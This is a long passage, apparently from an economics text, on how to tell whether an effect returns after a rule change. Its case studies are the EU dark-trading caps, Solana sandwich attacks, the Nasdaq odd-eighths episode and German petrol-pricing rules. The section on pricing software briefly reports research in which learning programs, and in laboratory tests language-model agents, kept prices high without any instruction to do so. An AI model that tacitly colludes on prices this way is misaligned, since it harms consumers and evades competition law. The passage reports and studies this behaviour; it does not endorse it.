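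Some routes don't fit the analyst's categories. A trader barred from hidden venues might split one large order into a thousand small ones on an open exchange, where few people would notice that they belong together. The hidden share of trading would stay low even though traders had regained secrecy. To catch this, the analyst has to measure secrecy itself, perhaps by how far prices move before a large order is complete. Such measures are usually noisier. After the 2005 change, for instance, the two groups' short selling moved together less closely, and this drop was very clear statistically. The same drop for their share prices was not very clear, probably because so many other things affect prices.

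### Rules that start on different dates

States and platforms often adopt similar rules in different years. Suppose a ban lowers hidden trading by 2 points in 50 companies from January and by 12 points in another 50 from July, and both effects stay constant. The average effect in the first month of the ban is −7. In the twelfth month it is −2, because by December only the January companies have been under the ban that long. The estimated return share is 71%, although hidden trading has not recovered at any company.

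Ordinary regressions add a further error. Goodman-Bacon (2021) worked out which comparisons they make when adoption dates differ, and some of them use early adopters as the comparison group for later ones. If hidden trading in the January companies recovers by 5 points between July and December, a comparison with them turns a steady 7-point fall in the July companies into a 12-point fall by December. A real return in one group thus exaggerates the effect in another. (The reverse error can make a lasting effect seem to vanish, as probably happened with the American banking rules that de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille re-examined.)

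Callaway and Sant'Anna (2021) instead estimate a separate effect for each starting date and each later period, comparing only against units that the rule has not yet reached. The analyst can then check whether the units that started on a given date later recovered. This leaves less data for each estimate, and there may be no comparison units left by the time long-run effects appear. In a network, spillovers from the ban may affect even companies that never come under it, which is why Tagawa combines separate starting dates with an exposure mapping.

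### Noise that lasts for weeks

This week's hidden share usually resembles last week's, so a chance dip can last for weeks. If a six-week dip happens to start soon after a rule change, it looks like a fall caused by the change, followed by a return.

Such *serial correlation* also makes estimates seem too precise. If the random part of one week's figure has a correlation of $\rho$ with the next week's, and the correlation dies away steadily, then $n$ weeks contain about as much information about the average as

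$$n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

independent weeks. With 90 weeks and a correlation of 0.8, this is only 10 weeks. An analyst who treats all 90 as independent reports a standard error about a third of its true size. A narrow interval of this kind can then pass an equivalence test and wrongly certify a full return.

Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan drew economists' attention to this problem in 2004. The usual remedy is to *cluster* standard errors, which allows all of a company's weeks to be related. Boehmer and colleagues clustered by company and by date. They also ran a placebo test on the first half of 2007, repeating their analysis for every 40-day window in which no rule changed. The test confirmed most of their results, but the spillover estimates adjusted for market conditions passed only one of its two versions.

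Clustered standard errors are reliable only when there are many clusters. If a rule covers three countries, the thousands of companies in them may provide little more than three independent observations of its effect.

### Trends that a check would miss

Noisy data can easily hide a trend from a test of the weeks before the rule. Suppose that, even without the ban, hidden trading in the affected companies would have risen by 0.25 points a week relative to the comparison group. Six weeks before the ban, the gap between the groups would differ by 1.5 points from its level when the ban starts. If the standard error is 1 point, a test for that week detects this difference only about one time in three. By week 20 of the ban, the trend has added 5 points, so a ban that lowers hidden trading by a constant 7 points appears to lower it by only 2.

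The econometrician Jonathan Roth has shown that testing whether two groups followed similar trends before a rule change, and reporting only the studies that pass, can make bias worse. Dette and Schumann's equivalence test is harder to pass because it requires evidence that any difference between those earlier trends was small. Ashesh Rambachan and Roth instead ask how much the conclusion would change if the groups drifted apart after the rule change about as fast as they had before it.

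Suppose the largest weekly change in the gap before the ban was 0.3 points, and the analyst allows a drift of up to that size in every later week. The week 1 estimate could then be wrong by up to 0.3 points, and the week 12 estimate by up to 3.6. A late effect of −2 could be anything between −5.6 and +1.6, even before allowing for random error. The analyst could still conclude that the gap fell early on, by about 7 points, but not that most of this fall had disappeared. The analyst must judge how much drift to allow, and an abrupt shock after the ban could exceed any change seen before it.

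### One experiment, hundreds of outcomes

Good natural experiments are rare, so researchers reuse them. Heath, Ringgenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Reusing Natural Experiments*, counted more than 80 papers that used the American short-sale pilot to study questions it was not designed for, including workplace safety and corporate innovation.

If a rule change has no effect, a test at the 5% level still has a 5% chance of finding one. For $S$ independent tests of this kind, the chance of at least one false finding is $1-(1-0.05)^S$, which is 64% for 20 tests. This chance is the same whether one team runs all 20 tests or 20 teams run one each.

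Heath and colleagues invented rule changes at random and tested them on 293 real measures of companies' finances and share trading. Even when none of the invented rules had any effect, the simulations produced at least 15 significant findings on average. When the rules reached different states at different times, the average was above 20 and the false-positive rate was 8% instead of 5%. Heath and colleagues link this higher rate to the problem that Bertrand and colleagues identified.

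They then applied stricter standards to published results.

| Natural experiment | Outcomes studied | Reported as significant | Still significant after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sale pilot | 434 | 219 | About a tenth |
| State laws restricting company takeovers | 114 | 73 | 28 |

The correction raises the required t-statistic (an estimate divided by its standard error). A single test needs about 1.96. Heath and colleagues suggest 2.5 after five earlier findings from the same experiment and 3.0 after twenty. The order of testing affects which results survive, so they tried both the order of publication and an order that put the rule's intended effects first. For the takeover laws, 28 results survived with one order and 27 with the other.

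A stricter significance threshold screens out falls that are due to chance, but it also makes more late effects statistically insignificant, which encourages false claims of a full return. For those claims, the correction has to be applied to the equivalence test instead. A stricter threshold also can't fix a poor comparison group, and Heath and colleagues stress that meeting one doesn't make a research design valid.

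Reusing the same rule change across studies also makes it harder to explain why an outcome recovered. If earlier studies have shown that the rule changed both trading costs and managers' decisions, a new study can't assume that its own outcome recovered only because trading costs changed. Heath and colleagues found that few papers on either experiment reconciled their explanation with the earlier findings.

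### A checklist for any study that reports a return

1. Did the outcome recover in the affected group, or did the comparison group move? The study should give separate figures for each.
2. Could the same agents, owners or software suppliers operate in both groups?
3. Does the "before" figure come from before anybody knew about the rule?
4. Did an extreme value trigger the rule, or did the researchers pick cases with large early effects?
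5. Did any other rule, fee or shock arrive between the early and late dates?
6. Do the early and late estimates cover the same units and the same agents?
7. Do the standard errors allow for lasting noise, and do pretend rule dates produce no effect?
8. How much drift between the groups would produce the same apparent return, and can the earlier data exclude it?
9. Would the measure detect a route that the researchers had not thought of?
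10. How many outcomes and dates have this study and earlier ones tried?

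## What happened when rules for automated trading changed?

The invented ban on hidden trading closely resembles a real one. On 12 March 2018, regulators across the European Union suspended ordinary trading of more than 700 companies' shares in *dark pools*, trading venues that keep orders secret until a trade has taken place. Traders moved most of the displaced trading to other venues that hide orders wholly or partly, and about half of the old dark trading came back soon after the suspensions ended. There is less evidence about a 2024 attempt to curb predatory bots on the Solana blockchain. The 1994 case of human dealers on the Nasdaq stock market contrasts with both.

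### How the European caps worked

A fund that wants to sell a million shares has good reason to hide its order, because traders who see it can sell first and push the price down before the fund has finished. A dark pool hides the order and usually completes trades at the midpoint between the best public buying and selling prices, which saves each side half the spread. European law normally requires trading venues to publish their orders, so dark pools operate under waivers.

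Regulators worried that public prices would become less reliable if too much trading was hidden. MiFID II, a package of EU rules, therefore put two caps on hidden trading under the main waivers. If one venue's hidden trading in a share exceeded 4% of all trading in that share on EU venues over the previous 12 months, that venue had to stop hidden trading in the share for six months. If hidden trading on all venues together exceeded 8%, they all had to stop. Large trades were exempt, and the minimum size for the exemption ranged from €15,000 to €650,000 depending on the share.

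MiFID II took effect on 3 January 2018, but incomplete data delayed the first suspensions until March. The delay let researchers separate the effect of the caps from the effects of the rest of the package.

Traders who lost the dark pools could use ordinary public order books, but they also had less visible options:

- *Periodic auctions* collect orders and match them at a single price. A typical auction lasts about a tenth of a second, and the operator publishes only a likely price and volume while it runs. The law treats these auctions as transparent, although they reveal very little between auctions.
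- *Systematic internalisers* are brokers and high-frequency trading firms that fill clients' orders from their own holdings.
- Dark pools for large trades remained open to anyone whose order was big enough.

Some of these routes existed because venue operators expected the caps and launched new auctions and new venues for large trades before the suspensions began.

### Where the trading went

Johann, Putniņš and colleagues (2019), in *Quasi-Dark Trading*, compared 614 companies suspended under the 8% cap with 468 that were not, using data up to 11 May 2018. The suspended companies were smaller on average and more often British from the start, so the researchers gave more weight to unsuspended companies that had looked likely to be suspended, based on factors such as size, country and earlier dark trading.

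The table gives each route's percentage of all trading. The last column is the weighted difference-in-differences estimate in percentage points.

| Route | Suspended: before, after | Not suspended: before, after | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark pools, ordinary trades | 5.25, 0.00 | 2.80, 2.67 | −3.9 (implied) |
| Dark pools, large trades | 2.37, 2.86 | 0.87, 0.87 | +0.65 |
| Periodic auctions | 0.66, 2.43 | 0.37, 0.61 | +1.26 |
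| Systematic internalisers | 18.85, 21.30 | 14.48, 16.77 | +0.80 |
| Continuous public order books | 46.45, 43.91 | 57.91, 53.69 | +1.18 |
| Scheduled auctions | 6.35, 7.80 | 4.73, 5.42 | +0.06 |
| Other private deals | 20.06, 21.65 | 18.84, 19.97 | −0.04 |

Johann and colleagues give no estimate for the blocked route, but the six other estimates imply a loss of about 3.9 points. Large dark trades, periodic auctions and internalisers together gained 2.7 of those points, which is a diversion share of about 70%. Public order books gained 1.2 points. (The paper describes the first gain as almost three times the second, but its own estimates give a ratio of 2.3.)

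The public order books' share of trading fell by 2.5 percentage points in the suspended companies and by 4.2 points in the others, which suggests that the caps slowed the decline. A before-and-after study of the suspended companies alone would have made it look as if the caps drove traders away from public markets.

A second method compared companies just above the 8% threshold with companies just below it. Periodic auctions still showed a clear gain of about 0.9 points, and large dark trades showed one of about 1.1 to 1.4 points. The gains for internalisers and public order books were no longer statistically distinguishable from zero, so the evidence for a move to periodic auctions is stronger than the evidence for a move to internalisers.

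Because venues had reported poor data on 24 companies, the ban that should have covered them in March did not apply until April. Periodic auctions gained no significant share of trading in these companies in March but did in April. This makes it hard to attribute the shift to something else that happened in March.

Early departures from the dark pools were probably not a serious problem for the baseline. Johann and colleagues suspect that traders had begun to leave before the ban, which would make the baseline too low, because dark trading was already below its average for the previous year. But the regulators' yearly figure of 7.92% for the suspended companies is a share of trading on venues only, while the 5.25% in the table is a share of all trading, including internalisers and private deals. As a share of venue trading, 5.25% becomes about 8.6%, which is above the yearly figure.

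### A fall and a partial return

The study by Johann and colleagues averages the two months after the ban into one figure, so it cannot show how quickly traders moved. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's financial markets regulator, published monthly figures in *DVC mechanism* (Guagliano, Guillaumie and colleagues, 2020). This working paper followed 608 shares that were under suspension from March to September 2018.

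| Share of trading on venues | January | April | August | End of September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark trading subject to the caps | Over 8% | 0% | 0% | Almost 4% |
| Periodic auctions | 0.7% | Under 3% | Over 4% | 3% |
| Both together | 9% | Under 3% | Over 4% | 7% |

The combined share had fallen by about 6 points by April. By August it had regained a little over 1 point, roughly one sixth of the loss or slightly more, entirely through periodic auctions. That fraction is probably too high an estimate of the return, because periodic auctions also grew in stocks that never came under a suspension, from under 0.4% of trading to about 1.3%.

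These figures leave out internalisers and large trades. On this narrow measure, the caps produced a large fall followed by a small re-emergence. Johann and colleagues measured all trading away from full public view and found that traders replaced most of what they had lost within two months, which is closer to immediate substitution. The two studies are compatible because they measure different outcomes, and whether the pattern is called re-emergence or substitution depends on which outcome an analyst picks.

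Researchers disagree more sharply about whether the caps improved public markets. Johann and colleagues found no effect on trading costs there, and their estimates were precise enough to rule out all but very small changes. Guagliano and colleagues found that trading in public markets became easier, and that volume there rose by about 10% in suspended shares relative to others. Ibikunle, Li and colleagues, in *Dark matters*, compared large British companies with others of similar size and found that trading costs rose after the suspensions. All three studies used difference-in-differences on the same rule change. Their samples differ, and Guagliano and colleagues followed the market until September while the other two studies stopped in May. Nobody has shown that these differences explain the disagreement.

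### Did the caps make periodic auctions grow?

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) doubted that the caps were the main cause. Its 2018 paper *Periodic auctions* examined daily auction volume in shares of the 350 largest companies on the London Stock Exchange, using data from the venue that handled about 90% of such auction trading in Britain.

| Shares | 3 January to 11 March | From 12 March | Growth | Increase |
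|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under the cap | £9.0m | £30.9m | 3.4 times | £21.9m |
| Not under the cap | £3.2m | £10.1m | 3.2 times | £6.9m |

The FCA reasoned that if the caps had been pushing traders into the auctions, auction volume should have grown much faster in capped shares than in uncapped ones. The growth was almost the same. Volume had also grown more than tenfold in both groups when MiFID II began, before any suspension. Some firms had told the FCA they were switching because of the caps, but it concluded that the caps could not be the sole explanation. It pointed out that the auctions also reduce the advantage of the fastest traders.

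This conclusion depends heavily on the choice of units, a problem Baker and colleagues warned about. If capped shares would otherwise have grown by the same percentage as uncapped ones, they would have reached £28.4 million a day, so the caps added only £2.5 million. If they would have grown by the same amount in pounds, they would have reached £15.9 million, so the caps added £15 million. The FCA's table alone cannot show which assumption is right.

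The larger European sample suggests that the caps mattered more than the FCA's ratios imply. In that sample, the auctions' share of trading rose 3.7 times in suspended companies and only 1.6 times in the rest. In Britain, a spillover into uncapped shares may have hidden part of the effect. Once a broker has connected its software to an auction for capped shares, it can easily send orders for uncapped shares there too, which would have raised their volume.

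### When only one dark pool closed

The 4% cap closed one dark pool for one share and left every other pool open. Traders hardly ever moved to another dark pool, even though that seems like the easiest way to adapt.

In *Competing for dark trades*, Irvine and Karmaziene studied 141 of these suspensions between 2018 and 2022. The average share in their sample was available in 19 dark pools, but only about two had handled any trades in it over the previous year. When the leading pool closed, trading in the others barely changed, except for shares that had traded in at most two pools before the ban. For those shares, about 7% of the lost trading moved to the second pool.

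Irvine and Karmaziene think the reason is that a hidden order can trade only if there is a matching order in the same pool. If the busiest pool closes and ten quiet ones remain, buyers and sellers don't know which one the other side will choose. If only one other pool is active, the choice is obvious. Other pools responded to the closures by making the suspended shares available, but this attracted almost no trading.

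Internalisers picked up an estimated 12% or so of the lost business, or €2.1 million a month out of €18 million. That percentage is rough because the €18 million is a change in a 12-month average, while the internaliser figure comes from half-yearly data. The estimated gain for public order books is similar but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The data cover only completed trades, so some of the missing business may be orders that were never matched.

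Their headline result, that a share's annual dark trading fell by more than half during a ban, also needs care. ESMA publishes only totals for the previous 12 months. A pool that handled 4% of trading every month and then stopped completely would still show 2% after six months. A fall of half in the annual figure can therefore mean that almost all monthly trading stopped. (Some fall might have come without a ban, since a pool triggers the cap after an unusually busy year, but this cannot explain why the other pools gained so little.)

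Dark trading fell when single pools were suspended and stayed lower for as long as the ban lasted. This counts against the idea that the network as a whole was trying to keep a certain amount of trading dark. Most of the pools were still open, so such a network could have restored the old level by agreeing on which of them to use. Traders' separate incentives better explain why the level didn't recover, because no trader gains by being the first to move to an empty pool.

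### When the suspensions ended

Most of the first suspensions under the 8% cap ended in September 2018. In the shares that Guagliano and colleagues followed, dark trading rose from zero to almost 4% of all trading by the end of that month, compared with more than 8% in January. Dark trading recovered through the same route as before, which had reopened when the suspensions ended.

Periodic auctions, the alternative route, lost share at the same time. ESMA's *Final Report Call for Evidence on Periodic Auctions* (2019) shows that their share of trading in these companies fell from 4.35% in July 2018 to 3.05% in September and 2.28% in February 2019. In shares that had never been under a suspension, the auctions' share never exceeded 1.2% and was 1.08% in February. The gap between the two groups therefore narrowed from more than 3 percentage points to 1.2. This reversal suggests that the ban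 had caused much of the original shift, and it is better evidence than the FCA's comparison of growth rates.

But the auctions did not fall back to their starting level of below 1% in the suspended shares. ESMA concluded that they remained attractive without a ban. Of the 33 organisations and firms that answered its questions, more than half agreed that the suspensions and the growth of the auctions were linked, but only about a quarter named avoiding the caps as the main reason. Many also liked being able to trade at or near the midpoint. Some had already paid to connect, which probably also helped keep the auctions in use after the suspensions.

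The caps could also produce a cycle without any change in traders' preferences. Suppose traders always want 9% of their trading in a share to be dark. After a six-month ban, the average for the previous 12 months is only 4.5%, well below the cap. It stays at 4.5% for another six months, because each new month of dark trading replaces a month from before the ban with the same level. The months of the ban then begin to drop out of the calculation, and the average rises. After 11 months of renewed dark trading, it reaches 8.25% and the next ban begins. An observer could easily mistake this cycle for a network that repeatedly returned to its earlier state.

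The UK abolished both caps in 2023. The EU replaced them in 2025 with a single 7% cap, across all venues, on trades at a price taken from another market. Irvine and Karmaziene expected a single cap of this kind to leave each share with one prominent dark pool, as before.

In the European shifts, investors wanted to hide their orders and pay less of the spread, while venue operators and internalisers wanted their business. None of them needed to care how much hidden trading there was in total. The automated share of that trading is hard to establish because none of these studies separates automated orders from manual ones. ESMA does describe trading as dominated by algorithms, and it considers a tenth of a second long enough for other firms' orders to join an auction, which no human trader could manage by hand. But people also took some of the decisive steps by designing the new auctions and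 choosing which venues their software could reach.

### Solana's public queue

Solana is a blockchain, a shared public ledger on which people trade digital tokens. In a *sandwich attack*, a bot looks for someone else's pending purchase. Suppose a user places an order for tokens priced at $100 and agrees to pay up to $102. The bot buys first, pushing the price to $102, the user buys at that price, and the bot immediately sells for a profit.

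A bot carrying out a sandwich attack has to see the order before it goes through. Solana has no built-in public queue of pending transactions, but a company called Jito Labs had added one through software used by many validators, the computers that process transactions. In March 2024, Jito closed the queue to curb sandwich attacks.

The attacks continued through private channels. In June 2024, the Solana Foundation removed more than 30 validator operators from a financial support programme for taking part in sandwich attacks. Helius, a Solana infrastructure company, reported in early 2025 that a single program had carried out about 1.5 million sandwich transactions in 30 days, and linked that program to a private queue.

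These figures show that the practice continued on a large scale, but not how much of it returned. Without comparable counts from before and after the closure, nobody can say whether the attacks fell and then returned or moved to private queues at once. The closure also applied to the whole blockchain on the same day, so there was no unaffected group of Solana users to compare against. A rise in attacks during late 2024 might just reflect the boom in token trading at the time.

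Almost all of the attacks were automated, since an attacker has only a fraction of a second to act, but people created the private queues. Bot owners wanted the profits, and validator operators could earn money by letting them see users' orders. Those two interests are enough to explain why the attacks continued.

### Nasdaq's missing eighths

In the early 1990s, human dealers set most of the prices on Nasdaq, quoting in eighths of a dollar (12.5 cents). Christie and Schultz (1994) found that dealers in 70 of 100 actively traded stocks almost never used odd eighths, such as 1/8 or 3/8. If everybody quotes only in even eighths, the gap between the buying and selling price can't be less than 25 cents. Dealers earned that gap, so the habit was profitable for all of them as long as nobody broke it. Christie and Schultz asked whether the dealers were colluding without an explicit agreement.

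National newspapers reported the finding on 26 and 27 May 1994. Christie, Jeffrey Harris and Schultz later found that dealers in Microsoft, Cisco and Amgen suddenly began to use odd eighths on 27 May, and the average spread in those shares fell by nearly half. Dealers in Intel and Apple did the same on the next trading day. In the two shares for which the researchers had each dealer's quotes, virtually all the dealers changed together.

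No rule had changed, so this was not strictly a rule-change test. Publicity made the old habit risky by inviting lawsuits and investigations. From 1997, new rules also required dealers to display customers' orders that offered better prices, so nobody can tell whether the apparently lasting fall in spreads would have held under newspaper pressure alone.

Of the groups discussed here, the Nasdaq dealers most plausibly shared a goal, because each benefited from a wide spread and could keep it only if the others cooperated. Yet their wide spreads collapsed faster than the other outcomes, while European investors and Solana's bot owners, who didn't need to agree on anything, found other ways to pursue their goals.

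## What happened when rules for pricing software changed?

Competition law punishes sellers who agree to keep prices high. Pricing programs might keep prices high without any agreement, as the price-matching programs did in the charger market. Two recent sets of rules restrict what such programs can do. Since April 2026, German petrol stations may raise their prices only once a day, and since 2024 American authorities have limited software that recommends rents. In Germany, the margin on petrol rose after the rule took effect. There are many legal documents about the American limits but very little data.

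### Programs that learned to keep prices high

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had simple programs compete on price in a simulated market. The programs used *Q-learning*, a trial-and-error method that keeps a running estimate of what each price will earn in each situation. Although the programs had no instructions to cooperate, after hundreds of thousands of rounds their profits typically settled 70–90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

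The researchers then forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its price in response, and within a few rounds both had returned to roughly their old prices. The forced cut usually lost money for the program that made it. But the programs could still keep prices high in their usual way, so this recovery is more like the marble rolling back after a flick than like re-emergence.

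Later simulations showed how much depends on the learning method. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that prices end up much closer to the competitive level if the programs also estimate what the prices they didn't choose would have earned. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel objected that a method needing so many rounds would be of little use to a real seller. (Language-model agents, which need no such training, have also kept prices high in the laboratory.)

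Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for a similar effect at German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available around 2017. No public record shows which stations bought it, so the researchers looked for abrupt changes in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how fast it responded to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures changed abruptly at about the same time. Stations with unusual prospects might have been more eager to buy the software, so the researchers also used adoption across each station's brand, which local conditions at one station hardly affect.

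Margins did not rise at German stations that adopted pricing software but had no local rival, or where only one of two competing stations adopted it. Where both adopted it, margins rose by 28% in the 2020 version of the study, after about a year. The programs may have slowly learned not to undercut each other, but the delay could also mean that owners slowly learned how to set them. In 2023, Brown and MacKay offered another explanation for high prices. If one seller can reprice faster than another, the slower one gains less from cutting its price, and both charge more. That doesn't easily explain why margins didn't change when only one of two stations adopted the software.

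### One price rise a day

By early 2026, German fuel stations were changing their prices more than 20 times a day, according to *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* (Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues, 2026). Prices rose and fell in seven or eight cycles a day, up from one some years earlier. Few people could keep that up by hand, so software probably sets most of these prices, but the study doesn't record which stations use it.

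The new rule took effect on 1 April 2026, a month after the Iran war began to push up fuel prices. Stations may raise prices only at noon but may cut them at any time. The government wanted to make prices more transparent and reduce short-term spikes.

Jung and colleagues, from the research institutes ZEW and DICE, compared the 14 days on either side of that date. They used the prices of about 15,000 stations and calculated each station's daily margin, meaning the price without taxes minus the wholesale price in Amsterdam, Rotterdam and Antwerp. The rule covered every German station from the same day, which left no comparison group. Instead of difference-in-differences, they used an *interrupted time series*, which extends the earlier trend and measures how far later margins depart from it:

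$$m_{i,t} = \alpha_i + \beta_1\,\text{Post}_t + \beta_2\,\text{Trend}_t + \beta_3\,(\text{Post}_t \times \text{Trend}_t) + \text{controls} + \varepsilon_{i,t}$$

Here $m_{i,t}$ is the margin of station $i$ on day $t$, $\alpha_i$ is a constant for each station, $\text{Post}_t$ is 1 once the rule applies, and $\text{Trend}_t$ counts days. The coefficient $\beta_1$ is the jump in the margin, and $\beta_3$ is any change in its slope. The controls cover weekdays and holidays. The method assumes that, without the rule, margins would have continued the linear trend of the previous fortnight, which is a strong assumption in the second month of a war.

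| Cents per litre | Petrol (E5) | Diesel |
|---|---|---|
| Jump in margin, range over three versions | 5.7 to 6.4 | 2.3 to 3.1 |
| 95% interval, version with all controls | 3.2 to 8.3 | −2.6 to 7.3 |
| Medium chains compared with small ones | −0.28 | −0.65 |
| Large chains compared with small ones | −0.81 | −0.93 |

The diesel interval includes both zero and 6 cents, so the data are consistent with either no effect or one as large as the effect on petrol. Diesel margins had swung by up to 20 cents in the fortnight before the rule, and two weeks of data can't separate an effect of a few cents from swings that large.

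The petrol increase at large chains was nearly nine tenths of the increase at small ones, so the estimates hardly support the study's description of the increase as concentrated among small and independent stations. ZEW's *The 12 O’Clock Fuel Regulation* (2026) quotes one of the researchers, Justus Haucap, who thinks large companies raised prices less because they are more likely to face antitrust scrutiny. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it.

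### Was it the rule, Easter or the oil shock?

Subtracting the wholesale price removes the direct effect of higher oil prices, but stations may pass on cost changes late. ZEW quotes Jacob Schildknecht, another of the researchers, as noting that petrol prices had adjusted to the war more slowly than diesel prices. Some of the April increase could therefore be stations catching up. But petrol margins had stayed within about 2 cents of their 31 March level for the two weeks before the rule, then jumped as soon as it began, and a gradual catch-up would be unlikely to cause a jump on that date.

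Easter is harder to dismiss as an explanation, because Good Friday fell on 3 April. Paha and Siebert (2026) found that petrol prices rose by just under 3 cents on the Thursday before it and by a similar amount on the Saturday after. Prices rose much less around the 1 May holiday in 2025, so Easter probably wasn't the whole cause. Jung and colleagues control for holidays in their main estimates, but wholesale markets close over Easter, so they had to estimate wholesale prices for those days. Their daily figures peak at about 8 cents that week. The margin then settled just under 6 cents above its old level, and Easter doesn't explain why it stayed higher after the holiday ended.

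The baseline may also be slightly inaccurate. The economics ministry proposed the rule on 11 March, a week before the data begin, so stations had time to react early.

The rule probably raised petrol margins in its first two weeks, but the size of the increase is quite uncertain. Neighbouring countries could provide a comparison group, and taz's *Studie* mentions that petrol prices rose especially strongly in Germany compared with its EU neighbours in the first days. Nobody seems to have developed that comparison into a full study.

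Reviews published later in the year are descriptive. Autohaus' *12-Uhr-Regel* reports that the federal government's first evaluation, in June, counted six to seven price changes a day and found that fuel had probably not become cheaper. In September, the motoring association ADAC called for the rule to be abolished. ADAC accepted that prices had become more predictable but said they had not fallen, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Spritpreise* (2026).

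None of this shows whether the 6 cents lasted, because other things affecting prices soon changed too. A temporary tax cut worth about 17 cents a litre began on 1 May. In the third quarter, petrol prices rose by 18.2 cents while crude oil fell by 2.7 cents, according to *Quartalsbericht der Markttransparenzstelle für Kraftstoffe veröffentlicht* (2026), a statement from the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority. Such a large increase in the gap between petrol and crude prices could easily hide the rule's effect.

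### Larger swings and early risers

The rule reduced the number of daily price peaks from seven or eight to one, but the remaining peak is large. According to ADAC figures in dpa's *Germany sees record swings in fuel prices under new rules* (2026), the gap between the highest and lowest price on an average day reached 14.6 cents for E10 petrol and 18.4 cents for diesel, compared with earlier records of 12.5 and 16.7 cents.

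A consumer service also found about 17,000 price increases outside the permitted time, at 2,995 of 15,240 stations, in official price data up to 11 May (dpa, *Nearly one in five German petrol stations breached new pricing rule*, 2026). The service excluded increases within half an hour of noon. The station operators' association blamed slow connections between tills, pumps and the reporting system.

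The 17,000 increases in 41 days average about 415 a day across the country, whereas the old pattern of seven a day per station would have produced more than 100,000 a day. Such increases were therefore less than 1% as common as under the old pattern, so a return to that pattern can't explain the higher margins. The Bundeskartellamt, which counts every deviation, found that 88% fell within ten minutes of noon and that the number was 21.8% lower in September than in April. Enforcement has nevertheless been light. Hesse was pursuing 10,813 suspected cases from April to October but had opened only 54 proceedings for fines, according to dpa-AFX's *Hessen verfolgt gut 10.000 Verdachtsfälle bei 12-Uhr-Tankregel* (2026).

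### What separate competition predicts

Two weeks before the rule began, Siemroth (2026), in *The Optimal Reset-Hour of a Once-Daily Petrol Price Increase Limit*, modelled two stations that compete with no coordination. In each hour $t$, a share $\lambda_t$ of drivers compare prices and the rest simply buy at their local station. If stations can change prices freely, each one charges

$$p_t = c + \frac{\tau}{\lambda_t}$$

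where $c$ is the cost of a litre and $\tau$ measures how much drivers mind travelling to the other station. The fewer drivers compare prices, the more both stations charge. In February 2026, the average price was highest at 7 a.m. (187.9 cents) and lowest at 7 p.m. (178.1 cents). With a cost of 150 cents, and if everybody compares prices at 7 p.m., about 74% of drivers do so at 7 a.m., when many have to fill up on the way to work.

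If stations may raise prices only once a day, around midday, they can no longer cut them in the evening and raise them again for morning commuters. In Siemroth's model, the best hour for the increase is 11 a.m. Stations then charge a single price all day, and the average price falls by 0.2 cents. Noon isn't among the five best hours, but going by the paper's hourly figures, a noon increase would save drivers almost as much, and the price would fall by less than 2 cents between one noon and the next.

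The average margin actually rose by about 6 cents and the daily price swing grew, both the opposite of what this particular model of separate competition predicted, so the model fails. That doesn't show that the stations were coordinating, because the model leaves out things that matter to a station acting alone. For example, it has no uncertainty about costs or demand, and its drivers keep buying at the same hours whatever happens to prices.

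Denter (2026), in *Strategic Pricing and Consumer Welfare under One-Sided Price Regulation*, adds uncertain demand to a model of one station with no rivals at all. Demand is low or high in each of two periods, the station's best prices for them are $p_L$ and $p_H$, and the price can't rise between the first period and the second. If the first period is slow, the station normally charges

$$\hat p = \frac{p_L + \gamma\, p_H}{1+\gamma}$$

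where $\gamma$ is the chance of high demand later. This is more than $p_L$, because a station that starts low can't charge more if business picks up. But $\hat p$ is also less than $p_H$, so the station charges less than it would like when demand does turn out high. The two effects on the average price cancel exactly.

In Denter's model, the average price rises only if the gap between high and low demand is so wide that the station charges $p_H$ even when demand is low. At that price it sells nothing until demand improves, and real petrol stations rarely set prices that stop all sales. The model therefore explains a high price at noon better than a higher average.

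ADAC's explanation is that oil companies add a risk premium at noon. A station that can't raise its price for 24 hours has a reason to charge more in case wholesale costs rise, as they often did in the spring of 2026. If ADAC is right, the premium should shrink when the oil market calms down. It should also have been larger for diesel, whose wholesale price was more volatile. The diesel estimate is smaller than the petrol estimate, but it is too imprecise to be strong evidence against ADAC's explanation.

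In a statement to the German parliament on the draft law, Haucap predicted weaker price cuts in the afternoon, because a station that cuts its price then also gives up margin that night. The risk that rivals will respond strengthens the incentive not to cut. German stations that start a price war at 2 p.m. cannot raise their prices again until noon the next day, whereas Calvano's programs could restore theirs a few rounds after a cut. Because the rule makes price wars last longer, it may well make them rarer. Longer price wars could support tacit coordination, but they also give each station a reason not to start one even without coordination.

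Austria has had a similar rule since 2011, but its results differ from Germany's. Siemroth cites a synthetic-control study that found a substantial short-run fall in prices, and later work suggesting that increased market transparency may have partly offset the fall over time. If so, Austria's experience is closer to re-emergence than Germany's. Austria also publishes the prices of only the cheaper half of stations, which gives each station an extra reason to cut its prices.

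### Re-emergence, overshoot or neither?

The answer depends on the outcome.

| Outcome | Before the rule | Under the rule | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price peaks per day | 7 to 8 | 1 | Lasting fall so far |
| Gap between highest and lowest price, E10 | At most 12.5 cents in ADAC's earlier records | 14.6 cents | Closest to immediate substitution |
| Price at 7 a.m. | Highest of the day | Among the lowest | Fall, measured over two weeks |
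| Average petrol margin | Level of late March | About 6 cents higher | A new increase |

The average margin initially rose by 8 cents, and only about a quarter of that increase had gone by the end of the study. Because the margin never fell below its original level, its rise is not a re-emergence or an overshoot. The swing in prices comes closer to a return by a new route, because stations lost most of their chances to raise prices but produced an equally large gap between high and low prices with a single jump. However, the peak now falls on anyone who has to buy soon after noon, rather than on commuters at 7 a.m.

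A price ceiling may provide a better test. The German cabinet approved one in December 2026, to start in January 2027 (Hansen, 2026, *Bundesregierung beschließt Spritpreisdeckel*). Tomaso Duso, who chairs Germany's Monopolies Commission, expects it mainly to limit the price peaks after noon, and he warned that stations could respond by cutting their prices less later in the day. His warning is a specific prediction of how margins would recover, made before the rule began. The research institute RWI calculated a saving of 0.2 to 0.65 cents a litre, but it assumed that stations don't react (cash.ch, 2026, *Studie*).

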